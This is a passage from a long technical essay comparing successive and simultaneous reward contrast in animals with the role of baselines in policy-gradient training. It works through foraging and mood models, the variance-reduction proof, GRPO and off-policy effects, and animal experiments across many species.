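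### What frustration theory explains badly

According to the theory, frustration should end once the rat expects the smaller reward. This fits what happens after a single cut, but not the behavior of rats that alternated daily between strong and weak sugar solutions, which reacted as much to the ninth switch to weak sugar as to the first. The theory gives a second reason to expect those rats to adapt, because they kept drinking through each disappointment and always got the stronger solution afterward, much as a rat rewarded on half its runs keeps running and then finds food. Frustration should therefore have disturbed them less by the ninth switch. The prediction does hold for rats whose pellets were cut twice, which showed contrast after the first cut but not the second.

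It is also unclear why a weakened sugar solution makes rats drink less without making them run to it more slowly. If the weaker solution frustrates them, the alley leading to it should become unpleasant too. The theory would need to explain why the sight of an alley brings back the frustration of missing pellets but not of weak sugar.

Another experiment is evidence against the idea that contrast affects only motivation. Rats drank the same sugar solution in two flavours. They got the first flavour when the solution was better than the other sugar they were getting, and the second when it was worse. In later tests the rats preferred the first flavour, more strongly when the contrast during training had been larger. Contrast had changed how good the sugar seemed, and the rats had learned from that. Contrast can therefore involve both motivation and learning. An emotional reaction could change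 the effective size of a reward, which could then train a lasting preference.

### When the past predicts the future

Frustration theory describes a feeling but doesn't explain why animals would evolve to have it. In 2013 John McNamara, Tim Fawcett and Alasdair Houston published a mathematical model in *Science* in which animals do best by showing contrast, even though a rat that eats less because its food used to be better seems to be making a mistake.

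In the model, conditions change between rich and poor in a way that the animal cannot fully predict. Fawcett, Fallenstein and colleagues explain how to set up such a world in *The evolution of decision rules in complex environments*. Conditions have a fixed chance of switching in each period, low enough that they usually stay the same from one period to the next. The animal can see whether conditions are rich or poor now, but it does not know how long they tend to last, because more than one pattern of change is possible and each can persist for a long time. It has to infer the current pattern from its own past experience. An ideal animal would do this using Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

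Suppose an animal lives in one of two worlds and starts out thinking them equally likely. In the mostly rich world, a rich day has a 5% chance of being followed by a poor one, and a poor day has a 20% chance of being followed by a rich one. In the mostly poor world, those chances are 20% and 5%. After ten rich days and then a poor one, by Bayes' rule, the animal should be about 82% sure that its world is mostly rich and put the chance of a rich day tomorrow at 17%. If it has had eleven poor days instead, it should be only 4% sure that its world is mostly rich and put the chance of a rich day tomorrow at 6%.

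Both animals face the same poor conditions, but the best response differs. Looking for food has drawbacks, such as exposure to predators. The animal from the rich background can rest and wait for conditions to improve, whereas the other cannot count on anything better and has to keep working. The first animal's lower effort is negative contrast. In the University of Bristol's *Why animals compare the present with the past*, Fawcett describes this animal as treating the bad spell as a temporary "blip".

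The same reasoning also predicts positive contrast. After ten poor days and one rich one, an animal should estimate a 17% chance that the good conditions will end tomorrow, against 6% for an animal that has had eleven rich days. The first animal should therefore work harder while the food lasts, because the second expects plenty for weeks and has less reason to hurry.

Contrast also fades in such a world. If the poor conditions continue for another ten days, the probability that the first animal should assign to rich conditions the next day falls from 17% to about 12%, and after twenty days to about 7%. The speed of this decline depends entirely on the numbers used for the two worlds, so the model can fit fast or slow recovery, and a measured recovery time is not a strong test of it.

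The account fits the results that the other theories explain poorly. A rat that alternates between strong and weak sugar has good evidence that every weak day is short, so it should keep holding back at the ninth drop. Bower's rats had a reason to save their effort in the one-pellet alley because eight pellets were available in the other. In both cases the rat's response depends on what it expects next, so it can hold back without being surprised, even when it is certain that the better reward is coming.

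Laboratory rats, however, gain little by waiting. In the standard experiment the rich conditions never return, and refusing weak sugar for five minutes does not bring the strong sugar back. Fawcett and colleagues accept this. They argue that the rat's rule evolved to exploit a link between past and future conditions, and that it looks irrational in the cage because the experiment removes that link. This is plausible, but contrast in the cage cannot by itself confirm the explanation, which also covers behaviour that does the rat no good.

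A better test would vary the pattern of change. Fawcett and colleagues suggest exposing groups of animals to conditions that switch between rich and poor with different probabilities, to see whether their reactions differ as the theory predicts. They also expect contrast to be stronger in animals that live on short-lived patches of fruit or nectar than in grazers. *Past experiences and future expectations generate context-dependent costs of foraging* describes an experiment closer to natural conditions. The researchers released gerbils into an enclosure with rich patches of food, made most of the patches poor for a time and then restored them. The gerbils foraged more in the rich period that followed the poor one, as the model predicts, though they may also have been hungrier by then.

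The model describes what an animal should do, but not what goes on inside it. It implies that a rat slows down because it is hopeful, whereas Amsel thought the rat was upset. The evidence from stress hormones and tranquillisers fits Amsel's explanation better. An unpleasant feeling could still have evolved to make animals wait, just as pain makes them rest an injured leg, so the two theories may describe the same behaviour at different levels. Fawcett and colleagues also note that other rules might produce similar effects. An animal that compares its present food with what it might find elsewhere should leave a declining source to explore, which could explain why the dogs in Riemer's experiment switched between boards.

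Rigoli, Friston and colleagues (2016), in *A Bayesian model of context-sensitive value attribution*, derive a comparison with the past from a different problem, which is how to judge a reward when both the reward and its setting are uncertain. In the simplest case,

**value of a reward = gain × (reward − expected reward)**

The gain is a number between 0 and 1, and it is larger when the animal is less sure what its surroundings offer. The expected reward can be a cautious estimate, somewhere between zero and what past experience suggests. Suppose a rat expects half its usual meal. A rat used to twelve pellets expects six, so a single pellet seems like a loss of five. If the rat is used to one pellet, it expects half a pellet, and the same meal seems like a gain of half a pellet.

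This formula subtracts expectation from reward, as a learning rule does, but it calculates what the reward is worth at that moment and does not change any habit. Finding reward minus expectation in an animal's brain or behaviour therefore does not show that the animal uses this difference to learn its habits. Rigoli and colleagues also report that people's choices show signs of subtracting the expected reward but not of dividing by it. Rats, which seem to respond to the ratio of new sugar to old, may judge rewards differently.

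### Mood as a running total of advantages

If an animal's past affects its present effort, it needs some compact record of how things have been going. Fawcett and colleagues mention the idea that moods do this job, by summing up recent experience and making the animal readier or less ready to act. Daniel Bennett, Guy Davidson and Yael Niv have connected the idea directly with policy-gradient training. In their *Psychological Review* article on mood as integrated advantage, whether a mood is good or bad depends on a running total of recent advantages, in which older ones gradually lose their weight:

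**new mood = decay × old mood + latest advantage**

Suppose the decay, a number between 0 and 1, is 0.8, and a rat that expects twelve pellets begins to find one. The rat cannot observe an advantage directly, but its prediction error can serve as an estimate. If the rat corrects 30% of each error, the errors over the first four trials are −11, −7.7, −5.4 and −3.8, with the worst on the first trial. Over the same trials, mood falls from 0 to −11, −16.5, −18.6 and just below −18.6. It is lowest on the fourth trial, then recovers to about −1.2 by the twentieth.

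A slump that deepens for a few trials and then passes resembles the behavior of Crespi's rats. Neither the prediction error nor the expectation has that shape by itself. The match depends on the numbers chosen, and Bennett and colleagues designed the theory to explain human moods, not runway speeds. But the example shows how a quantity from a learning rule could account for an effect that looks like motivation.

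In their theory, mood also speeds up learning. Engineers often train networks with momentum, which carries part of each change over into the next. Successive changes that point the same way add up, which speeds up training, while changes that point in different directions tend to cancel out, which reduces the effect of chance. Full momentum requires storing a direction of change for every adjustable number in the network. Bennett and colleagues propose that an animal can approximate it with mood alone, by adding some of its mood to the latest advantage when it updates its policy. An ordinary result then strengthens the action that led to it after a run of good results, and weakens it after a run of bad ones.

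Mood's effect on learning helps an animal when its actions are improving and one success makes further successes likely, but it can also mislead. In an earlier study, Eran Eldar and Niv gave people a large win or loss in a wheel-of-fortune draw between two rounds of slot machines. People with unstable moods later preferred the machines they had played after a win, although those machines paid no better. Their mood after the draw had affected what they learned about the machines, which were unrelated to the draw.

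The theory partly connects motivation and credit by explaining how disappointments could leave a state that outlasts them and affects later learning. But in the theory's basic form, mood changes behaviour by changing updates to the policy, and contrast seems to involve a more immediate effect. A tranquilliser can make a downshifted rat drink more within a five-minute session, and a slower run down an alley is a change in effort more than in choice. To explain these results, mood would also have to control how vigorously the animal uses its existing habits, which is the role that Hull gave to incentive and Dayan to his motivational system.

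### What a machine would need

Machine training already uses momentum, a running average of recent gradients, but this does not give a policy moods. The training program stores the average separately from the policy and discards it when training ends. The policy cannot detect that its recent updates were mostly negative, and it does not reduce its effort in response. A critic's prediction or a group average is also outside the policy, unlike the expectation that a rat brings into the alley.

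On the motivational view, a machine would therefore show contrast only if the acting policy formed expectations of its own. It would need some memory of recent rewards, or of signs of them, and that memory would have to affect its next action. Training could produce such a policy without a baseline. Suppose a designer trains a policy with memory in a game where food alternates between plentiful and scarce, effort is penalized, and the usual length of each stretch varies from game to game. The best policy would then work less after a fall from plenty than after a long period of scarcity, for the reason that McNamara and colleagues give. It would still do so after training ended and its weights were fixed, because the expectation would form in its memory during each game. A policy without such a memory would respond to the same poor conditions in the same way whatever had come before, even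 if every update in its training had compared a reward with a baseline.

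## The case that a baseline leaves no mark on what is learned

The third view rests on the standard statistical result that subtracting a baseline from the reward changes how much individual updates vary, but not their average. People who hold this view regard the baseline as a control variate, which statisticians subtract from noisy measurements to reduce the noise without changing the mean. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces baselines this way. If a baseline does nothing else, we can't draw conclusions about the trained policy from the baseline's resemblance to a rat's expectation, because training without it would eventually have produced the same policy.

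### Why the baseline cancels out

In full, the update for a softmax policy with one preference per action has two parts:

**action taken: change in preference = step size × (reward − baseline) × (1 − its probability)**

**every other action: change in preference = −step size × (reward − baseline) × its probability**

Suppose two actions give rewards of 10 and 8, the learner takes each half the time, and the step size is 1. With no baseline, taking the first action raises its preference by 10 × 0.5, or 5. Taking the second action lowers the first action's preference by 8 × 0.5, or 4. Subtracting a baseline of 9 turns the rewards into +1 and −1, so the first action's preference rises by 0.5 whichever action the learner takes.

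| Action taken | Change in first action's preference, no baseline | Change with a baseline of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| First (pays 10) | +5 | +0.5 |
| Second (pays 8) | −4 | +0.5 |
| Average | +0.5 | +0.5 |

The same cancellation happens in a large network. In Williams's formula, the baseline multiplies a weight's eligibility, which is a fractional change in the probability of the action taken. To find the average update, we multiply each action's eligibility by the action's probability and add up the results. The multiplication turns each fraction back into a plain change in probability, so the baseline contributes

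**−baseline × sum of the changes in every action's probability = −baseline × 0**

The actions' probabilities always add up to 1, so any changes to them add up to zero. Williams used this to prove that the average update points towards higher expected reward whatever the baseline.

The proof holds only if the baseline does not depend on the action it is used to evaluate. The baseline can depend on the prompt, past rewards or other answers to the same prompt, and it can be badly out of date. If both rewards in the example fell by 5 while the baseline stayed at 9, the first action's preference would change by −2 or +3, which still averages +0.5.

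GRPO's group mean includes the score of the answer being judged, which seems to break the condition. Han and Hu show that this only makes the average update smaller, by a quarter in a group of four, which an engineer can offset with a larger step size. The proof covers only subtraction, so it doesn't apply to GRPO's division by the standard deviation. In a large group, the standard deviation is 0.5 for a question the model gets right half the time and about 0.1 for one it gets right 99% of the time. Dividing by it therefore scales up the second question's updates about five times as much as the first's. This changes how much each question influences training, but not which answers training favours within a question.

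### Credit is relative even without a baseline

The two-part rule also shows that policy-gradient training compares actions with one another even when the baseline is zero. An action's preference rises by its reward × (1 − its probability) when the learner takes it, and falls by the other action's reward × its own probability when the learner takes something else. Weighting each case by how often it happens gives

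**average change in preference = step size × probability of the action × (its reward − average reward)**

In the example, the first action's average change is 0.5 × (10 − 9), or +0.5. The 9 is the average reward, which appears in the formula even though the learner never subtracted it. *Small steps no more* (2025), a theoretical paper, derives the same expression for a learner with no baseline.

With 1,000 added to both rewards and no baseline, the first action's preference changes by +505 or −504, but the average change is still +0.5. Han and Hu describe the policy gradient as the covariance of reward and eligibility, a measure of how far the two rise and fall together. Adding a constant to either one does not change their covariance.

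The answer that scored 5 alongside three answers that scored 9 would therefore become less likely on average even without a baseline. Suppose the model gives each of the four answers a quarter of the time, and treat each answer as an action with its own preference. With a step size of 1, the poor answer's preference rises by 3.75 when the model gives it and falls by 2.25 when the model gives one of the others. Since the others together come up three times as often, the average change is −0.75. Subtracting a baseline of 8 from each score leaves this average the same, but the poor answer's preference then falls whichever answer the model gives.

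The comparison between actions comes from the policy itself, because it divides a fixed total probability among them. An action with a reward of 8 loses probability when the alternative has a reward of 10 and gains it when the alternative has a reward of 6. Transfer tests are designed to detect whether a trained policy values an option according to the alternatives it encountered during training. If a policy did, that result alone would not show that the baseline was responsible. Researchers would also have to train matching policies with and without a baseline and find a difference between them.

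### The baseline that reduces noise most

In 1990 Peter Dayan worked out which baseline reduces scatter most for a learner with two actions. It weights each action's reward by the probability of the other action. This differs from the average reward, which Sutton had proposed in his 1984 thesis without proving it was the best choice. If a baseline were an expectation, we might suppose that the average reward would be the best one.

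When the learner takes both actions equally often, the two baselines are the same. Now suppose it chooses the action worth 10 on 90% of trials and the action worth 8 on the other 10%. Its average reward is 9.8, but Dayan's baseline is 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 10, or 8.2. With a baseline of 8.2, the preference for the better action rises by 0.18 whichever action the learner takes, so the updates have no variance. With the average reward as the baseline, the preference rises by 0.02 after the common action and by 1.62 after the rare one. Weighted by how often the learner takes each action, these changes also average 0.18.

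*The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Weaver and Tao, 2013), which dates from 2001, covers tasks that go on indefinitely, where an action can affect many later rewards. Weaver and Tao proved that the best constant baseline for these tasks approaches the long-term average reward as the discount factor approaches 1, so that distant rewards count almost as much as immediate ones. In a test with three situations, they made 300 estimates of the update for each baseline and discount factor. The best baseline was about 0.6 times the average reward with a discount factor of 0.4, and very close to the average with a factor of 0.99.

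One method keeps a running average of all past rewards, much as a rat might, in order to reduce noise. In other tasks, the same aim leads to a different baseline. Han and Hu point out that the group mean may be far from the best baseline for language models, because longer answers tend to produce larger updates and length is often correlated with reward. This supports the statistical view, since a baseline can reduce noise well without being an accurate expectation of reward.

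### What the finished policy keeps

Supporters of the statistical view also argue that the baseline is part of the training program, not the policy. When training ends, engineers can delete the critic without changing the policy's answers. If the baseline is a group mean, there is nothing to delete, because the program stops computing it.

A rat enters the alley expecting a certain reward, so it can react when the reward is smaller. A finished policy has no stored baseline to compare a new reward with, so if users began to rate its answers 5 instead of 9, it would go on answering as before.

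This argument is not enough on its own, because something absent from the final product can still have shaped it, as a mould shapes a pot. To conclude that the baseline left no trace, we also need the first argument. If two training runs started from the same weights and always applied the exact average update, one with a baseline and one without, their weights would be identical at every step, so no later test of behaviour could tell the two policies apart.

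The trainer and policy are also less separate in some systems, where the actor and critic share all but their final layers. Training the critic to predict reward then changes layers that the policy uses. Deleting the critic's output leaves those changes in place, so the policy may still contain something like a reward prediction. The proof does not cover this, because it concerns the number subtracted from the reward, not the training of the network that produces it. GRPO avoids the problem because it has no critic.

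### Few samples and large steps

In practice, training estimates the average update from a few answers, changes the policy, and then collects new answers from the changed policy. The proof shows that a baseline does not alter the average change in preferences, but the average change in behaviour can still differ.

For example, suppose the two actions with rewards of 10 and 8 both start with a preference of 0, the step size is 1, and the learner happens to take the worse action first. Without a baseline, the better action's preference falls to −4 and the worse action's rises to +4, so the chance of taking the better action drops from 50% to about 0.03%, or roughly once in 3,000 attempts. With a baseline of 9, the chance rises to 73% whichever action comes first. With a step size of 0.01, the difference almost disappears, because the chance of taking the better action after one update averages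 about 50.25% with or without the baseline.

*Small steps no more* proves that the unlucky learner, with no baseline and any constant step size, eventually chooses the best action almost every time, provided that no two actions have the same average reward. This strongly supports the statistical view if training can go on forever. In a finite run, early bad luck could still determine what the policy does when training stops.

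Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, showed that noise alone does not explain the baseline's effect. They used natural policy gradient, a variant that divides each update by the probability of the action taken, so that rare actions change more. Their learner had three actions with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, and it initially chose the worst one almost 88% of the time. They compared two baselines, set equally far above and below the value that minimises noise, so both made the updates equally noisy. With the higher baseline, all 15 runs ended at the best action. With the lower one, some runs settled on the action that earned 0.7.

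A low baseline works like a reference reward that starts too low. It leads the learner to favour whatever it has just done, which Chung and colleagues call committal behaviour. They saw the same pattern in a simulated four-room building with the best goal in the farthest room. Policies trained with lower baselines became predictable sooner and tended to get stuck, and those trained with the lowest baseline never learned to reach any goal in time.

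Earlier work proved that natural policy gradient without a baseline can settle permanently on a worse action. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) adds a proof that the method is certain to reach the best action eventually if the baseline is the policy's average reward. When one action dominates, its reward is close to that average, so updates barely reinforce it and the other actions keep some chance of being tried. Reaching the best action can still take a long time. In one simulation, a learner that initially chose the second-best of 20 actions 88% of the time needed about eight million updates to move away from it.

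These results contradict the claim that a baseline never affects what a policy ends up doing, but the effect depends heavily on step size. *Zero Collapse* (2026) describes policies trained on tasks where the reward drops abruptly to zero. With a small step size, a baseline prevented most of the repeated falls in reward that occurred without one. With a step size ten times larger, training could fail even with a baseline, and when the program adjusted the step size automatically, the baseline made much less difference. None of these effects resembles a rat's reaction to a smaller meal, because a baseline can influence which action becomes a habit and how early, but it does not make the finished policy respond to a fall in reward.

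### Training on old answers

The proof also assumes that the policy being trained produced the answers. When the answers come from a slightly older version of the policy, as they often do in large training systems, the baseline can change even the average update.

Suppose an old policy took the two actions equally often, and a new policy learns only from those attempts, without correcting for the fact that a different policy made them. With no baseline, the new policy settles on choosing the better action about 56% of the time. With a baseline of 7 it settles at 75%, and with a baseline of 9 it moves towards 100%. The rewards and attempts are the same in all three cases, but the policies differ because a lower baseline pushes the new policy more strongly to copy the old one, including its mistakes.

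Engineers can correct for data from an older policy by weighting each answer by how likely the new policy is to give it, relative to the old one. These weights vary enormously for long answers, so training programs usually limit them. Han and Hu show that when the weights are limited, adding a constant to every reward can change the average update. According to *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025), a positive baseline can then make a policy more deterministic, while a negative one discourages large moves away from the policy that produced the data.

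Researchers at Meta use this effect deliberately in a method called AsymRE, which sets the baseline below the group mean. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) analyses this as adding a pull towards imitating an older version of the model. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (Cao, Yuan and Xie, 2026) interprets the same shift as pessimism, meaning caution about answers that are rare in the data. A policy trained this way stays closer to its earlier behaviour, even after the training program has discarded the baseline.

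## Whether subtracting an expectation is enough to produce contrast

After a cut in reward, a learner that compares reward with expectation gets a negative error on every trial until its expectation catches up. A worked example shows that even a long run of these errors need not produce successive negative contrast, which requires the learner to perform worse than an unshifted control.

### A cut from 10 to 2

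This example uses invented numbers and does not model any particular experiment. A learner makes the same response on every trial, such as running down an alley, and follows the reinforcement-comparison rule. Its preference for that response and its reference reward both start at 0, and both step sizes are 0.1. After each trial, the learner calculates the error, which is the reward minus the reference reward, and adds a tenth of it to both the preference and the reference reward.

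For the first hundred trials the reward is 10. The first error is 10, so the expectation and the preference both rise to 1. The second error is 9, so they rise to 1.9, and by the hundredth trial both are almost 10. The reward then drops to 2. The next error is −8, which lowers the preference to 9.2. It falls to 8.48 on the next trial and keeps falling towards 2. A control learner that always received 2 has a preference of 2, so the shifted learner approaches the control's level from above and never goes below it.

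The preference cannot undershoot because it and the reference reward add up the same errors. The errors stop when the reference reward reaches 2, and by then the preference is also 2. A larger step size for the preference would not make it undershoot. If the step size were 0.2, the preference would always be twice the reference reward, so it would fall from 20 to 4, and the control's preference would also be 4. Fuller versions of the rule make smaller changes to responses that are already likely, but this applies to both increases and decreases, so with small steps the preference falls along the same path it rose.

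After the cut, each reward is worse than expected, so running weakens trial after trial. But this removes only the extra strength that the larger reward had given it. For running to fall below the control's level, the learner needs some other mechanism.

### Letting the error affect performance

One possibility is that disappointment affects how fast the learner runs as well as what it learns. Suppose its speed is

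**speed = reference reward + 1.1 × latest error**

After the first small reward, the reference reward is 9.2 and the latest error is −8, so the speed drops from 10 to 9.2 − 8.8, or 0.4. On the next trial the speed is 8.48 − 7.92, or 0.56, and it then recovers towards 2 as the errors shrink. The control has no errors left and runs at 2 throughout. The shifted learner therefore shows contrast and recovers from it, although the rule for updating its expectation has not changed.

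In this example, speed undershoots only if the weight given to the error is above 0.9, which is 1 minus the step size of the reference reward. With a weight of exactly 0.9, speed drops straight to 2 and stays there. With a weight of 0.5, it drops to 5.2 and then falls gradually to 2. Daniel distinguishes the same three outcomes in real experiments: contrast, immediate adjustment to the new reward, and gradual adjustment. Two animals could therefore learn in the same way and differ only in how strongly a disappointment affects their behaviour.

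If expectation adjusts faster, a weaker reaction is enough to produce undershoot. *A System Computational Model of Implicit Emotional Learning* assumes, for simplicity, that the expected response on each trial equals the last one experienced. In the running example, an expectation that changed this quickly would produce undershoot with any positive weight, but only for one trial.

The added term could be interpreted as frustration, but the formula does not reproduce everything that rats do. It predicts the lowest speed on the first run after the cut, whereas Crespi's rats took several trials to reach their slowest. Using a running total of recent errors, as in Bennett's theory of mood, would delay the low point. The formula also predicts that a rise in reward from 2 to 10 would increase speed to 11.6, an overshoot as large as the undershoot. It therefore needs a limit on speed to explain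 why positive contrast is harder to find. It cannot explain Bower's results with two alleys, because the errors disappear once the rat knows what each alley contains.

### Capped and decaying preferences

Undershoot can also arise in the stored preference itself. Suppose the preference can't rise above 5. With a reward of 10, it reaches this cap while the reference reward keeps rising to 10. When the reward is cut to 2, the resulting errors lower each number by a total of 8, taking the reference reward from 10 to 2 and the preference from 5 to −3. The preference stays there because no errors remain to raise it. The control's preference never reached the cap and is still 2.

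A capped preference would explain why increases and decreases in reward have different effects. A learner moved from 2 to 10 ends at 5, just like one that always received 10, so it shows no positive contrast. But the learner never recovers from a cut in reward, whereas Crespi's rats did. The cap must also apply to the preference itself, because if only running speed were capped, the preference would still climb to 10 and then fall back to 2 without undershooting. A theory like Capaldi's, in which disappointing rewards weaken habits, would need a limit of this kind or some other addition to produce undershoot.

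Suppose instead that the preference also decays toward 0, losing a tenth of its value on each trial. During long training on any steady reward, the errors shrink and the preference drifts back to 0. After the cut, it falls for nine trials to about −3.1 and then returns to 0, while the control's preference stays at 0. The slump in Crespi's rats also deepened and then passed.

| Trials since the cut | Preference, simple rule | Speed with error added | Preference capped at 5 | Preference that decays |
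|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| 1 | 9.2 | 0.4 | 4.2 | −0.8 |
| 2 | 8.48 | 0.56 | 3.48 | −1.44 |
| 5 | 6.72 | 0.95 | 1.72 | −2.62 |
| 10 | 4.79 | 1.38 | −0.21 | −3.10 |
| 20 | 2.97 | 1.78 | −2.03 | −2.16 |
| 50 | 2.04 | 1.99 | −2.96 | −0.23 |
| Unshifted control | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

With a decaying preference, a learner that gets 10 ends long training with the same preference as one that gets 2, whereas rats keep running faster for the larger meal. Shorter training partly avoids this mismatch. If the reward is cut after only ten trials, the learner on the larger reward still has a preference of 3.9 against 0.8 at the cut, and it falls below the control from the sixth trial afterward.

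Language model training has something like this decay. Many training programs penalise a model for moving away from a reference policy, usually a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning began. The penalty pulls the model's preferences back towards the copy's. But undershoot would also require errors that push a preference down, and when a policy has several possible answers, errors from an outdated baseline cancel out on average. A penalty might therefore make a temporary undershoot possible in a run with few samples or large steps, but there is no reason to expect one in general.

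### Which baselines resemble which kind of contrast

A running average or a slow critic behaves most like the expectation in successive contrast. Both lag behind a cut in reward, so the computed advantages are too low for a while, but this lag alone does not make the policy perform worse than a control.

In one kind of choice, a lagging expectation may be enough to produce something like contrast. Sutton and Barto describe a learner that always picks the action with the highest estimated reward. Estimates that start too high make it switch from one action to the next, and a reference reward that starts too high has a similar effect. If the rewards for every option were cut, the learner's estimates would also be too high, and it would switch more than a learner with accurate estimates would. However, this learner has no policy-gradient baseline, and the extra switching occurs only if it has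 high expectations of several options at once.

When all rewards are cut uniformly, the group mean falls with them, so subtracting it produces nothing like successive contrast. But subtracting the mean gives a reward of 5 an advantage of −3 when the other three rewards in its group are 9s, and +3 when they are 1s. A reward's effect therefore depends on other rewards from the same period, as in simultaneous contrast.

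This matches Bower's experiment only partly, because his rats met the two rewards in different alleys. In machine training, the alleys would correspond to two questions, each with its own group of answers. If every answer to one question earned 1 and every answer to the other earned 8, all the answers would score 0. The program would have to average across both questions to give the one-pellet alley a low score. The mean would then be 4.5, and the two rewards would score −3.5 and +3.5. But this baseline would be the same for all answers to a given question, so it would still cancel out of the average update. Bower's rats, by contrast, ran more slowly in the poorer alley throughout the experiment.

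Even within one group, training without a baseline would on average shift probability from an answer worth 5 to answers worth 9. We can therefore infer from the type of baseline what training compares a reward with, but not whether the policy will show the corresponding kind of contrast.

### Animals that adjust without contrast

Some animals behave much like the simple rule in the example, learning about a reward and adjusting when it shrinks without falling below the controls. Papini (2014), in *Diversity of Adjustments to Reward Downshifts in Vertebrates*, distinguishes this outcome from a null result, in which animals given large and small rewards behave alike before and after the cut and may never have noticed the difference. If the groups behaved differently before the cut, the absence of contrast afterwards is more informative, because the animals had distinguished the two rewards.

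In 1997, for example, Papini gave pigeons a single trial a day, in which they had to peck a key ten times for either one or fifteen food pellets. The birds learned faster for fifteen, so the amount mattered to them. When he cut the reward from fifteen pellets to one, they adjusted but did no worse than pigeons that had always received one. Yet like rats, pigeons rewarded on only some trials sometimes persist longer when the food stops than those rewarded on every trial. Frustration theory explains both this persistence and contrast by the same emotional state, so it does not predict that an animal will show one without the other.

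Toads gave similar results with water as the reward. They absorb water through their belly skin, so experimenters can set the size of the reward by how long a toad sits in it. In an experiment that Papini describes, toads had one trial a day, and experimenters cut their time in the water from 1,280 seconds to 80. The toads showed no contrast in how quickly they approached the water or how much they took up. Goldfish either adjusted gradually to a poorer reward or did not adjust at all, though they could clearly tell the rewards apart. Experiments with turtles have also found no contrast.

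In 1975 the psychologist M. E. Bitterman used such differences to argue that contrast and related effects share a mechanism that fish lack, which suggested that a new form of learning had evolved in vertebrates. Later results with starlings count against limiting this mechanism to mammals. In 2009 Freidin, Cuello and Kacelnik let starlings find mealworms in one of three cups, then put turkey crumbs in all three. The birds ate less than starlings that had always received turkey crumbs, and moved between cups more often. A lagging expectation might explain the switching if the birds expected mealworms in every cup, but they had found them in only one.

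Honey bees also show contrast. *Positive and negative incentive contrasts lead to relative value perception in ants* describes experiments in which bees reacted negatively when a feeder became poorer but did not interrupt their feeding when it became richer. The paper also mentions that animals often respond less when conditions differ from those in which they learned, whether the change is good or bad. This would add to the effect of a cut and partly hide the effect of a rise. A change in the taste of food could therefore push performance below the controls' level even if the animal did not compare values. This explanation is less likely for the rats that reacted as strongly to their ninth drop in sugar as to their first.

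Because bees show contrast, it is hard to treat contrast as a sign of a specifically mammalian emotion. Bees and rats may not share a mechanism, though, since similar behaviour can evolve separately. An animal that shows no contrast is also not necessarily indifferent to losing a reward. Green and colleagues review evidence that frustration makes pigeons, fish and fowl aggressive, as it does several mammals.

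### Disputed results in chickens and dogs

Davies, Nicol and Radford (2015), in *Effect of reward downshift on the behaviour and physiology of chickens*, measured both approach and eating in 32 hens. Half walked through a tunnel to plain food, and the other half, the controls, walked to the same food flavoured with orange oil, which hens like less. On the seventh trial, all the hens got the flavoured food. Those used to plain food immediately ate less than before, but not reliably less than the controls. On the next trial they reached the bowl as quickly as before, and they only gradually lost their lead over the controls.

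The hens' approach to the bowl resembles the simple rule's slow decline, whereas their eating changed as soon as they tasted the new food. A hen, like a rat in a runway, cannot react to new food before reaching it, so this difference does not mean that the hens learned by two different rules.

Davies and colleagues doubted that their result showed a real difference between chickens and starlings. The hens' two foods looked the same and were equally nourishing, whereas the starlings were given two different foods, turkey crumbs and mealworms. The hens had also eaten both of their foods before the test, and in rats, earlier experience of the poorer reward can weaken contrast. The hens clearly preferred the plain food, so they had noticed the difference, but perhaps the loss was too small to cause a strong reaction.

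A first report of contrast in dogs failed to replicate. In 2009, Bentosela and colleagues had trained 13 pet dogs to look at an experimenter's face for food. Dogs switched from dried liver to dog-food pellets refused more food than the controls, but they did not look at the experimenter for less time. In *A reappraisal of successive negative contrast in two populations of domestic dogs* (2016), Riemer, Ellis and colleagues repeated the task with 24 pet dogs and 21 dogs from rescue kennels, using sausage as the better food. They tested nearly every dog in two conditions, one with a switch from sausage to dry food and one with dry food throughout.

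The dogs showed no contrast in looking or in refusals. The same dogs looked at the experimenter for an average of 17.3 seconds per trial after the cut, compared with 15.4 seconds at the same stage of the session with only dry food. Only dogs that had the dry-food session first showed this difference. Dogs that had the sausage session first looked for about as long in both, perhaps because the sausage had given them a lasting liking for the task.

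The task also makes looking hard to interpret. Dogs look at people to ask for food, so a disappointed dog might keep looking in the hope of getting more sausage. The control dogs, which had eaten only dry food, might also have tired of it, which would lower the control level and hide contrast. The later food-board experiment by Riemer and colleagues did not rely on looking, and the only measure that showed contrast was the dogs' switching between boards.

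### Rats that show contrast in drinking but not in running

Differences in food, apparatus or measurement could always explain a difference between species. Rats working for sugar solution provide a closer test, because the same animal can show contrast in one response and not in another. Flaherty and Caprio found this in 1976, when they cut the concentration of the sugar solution at the end of a runway from 32% to 4%.

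Sastre, Lin and Reilly (2005) tried four times to find instrumental and consummatory contrast together. In their first experiment, rats pressed a lever five times for 30 seconds of access to a strong sugar solution, which the experimenters later replaced with weak saccharin. In the first session after the change, the number of licks fell by more than a thousand, to well below the control level. The rate of lever pressing also fell, but only to the control level.

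The experimenters then removed the lever and made the rats lick an empty spout to earn the drink. Working and drinking now required almost the same movement, yet the rats still showed contrast only in drinking. The result was the same in a third experiment, which cut the sugar from about 34% to about 4%, and in a fourth, in which rats ran down an alley for the same solutions. In the alley, contrast in drinking lasted two sessions, while the shifted rats ran about as fast as the controls in every session after the cut.

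The third experiment suggests what the rats were doing instead of drinking. In the first session after the cut, the shifted rats went back to the empty spout while the weak sugar was available and licked it about 168 times on average, compared with about twice for the controls. The rats that drank least licked the empty spout most. In the alley, some of the shifted rats seemed to retreat towards the start after tasting the weak solution.

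Sastre and colleagues therefore suspected that the rats were disappointed but that their working responses did not show it. A rat may not work more slowly if it searches for the missing sugar by returning to the spout that used to produce it. The trials in the runway experiment also ended differently from those in the usual pellet experiments, where the experimenter removes the rat once it has eaten. Here each rat stayed with the weak sugar solution for the full 30 seconds. Sastre and colleagues proposed giving one trial per session and making the rats finish the solution before leaving.

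Weinstein did report contrast in lever pressing for sweet solutions in a few experiments in the 1970s, but Sastre and colleagues could not reproduce the results. Papini points out that in one of Weinstein's experiments the lever was close enough to the drink for a rat to press and drink at the same time. A rat that backed away from the weak sugar solution would therefore also have pressed less.

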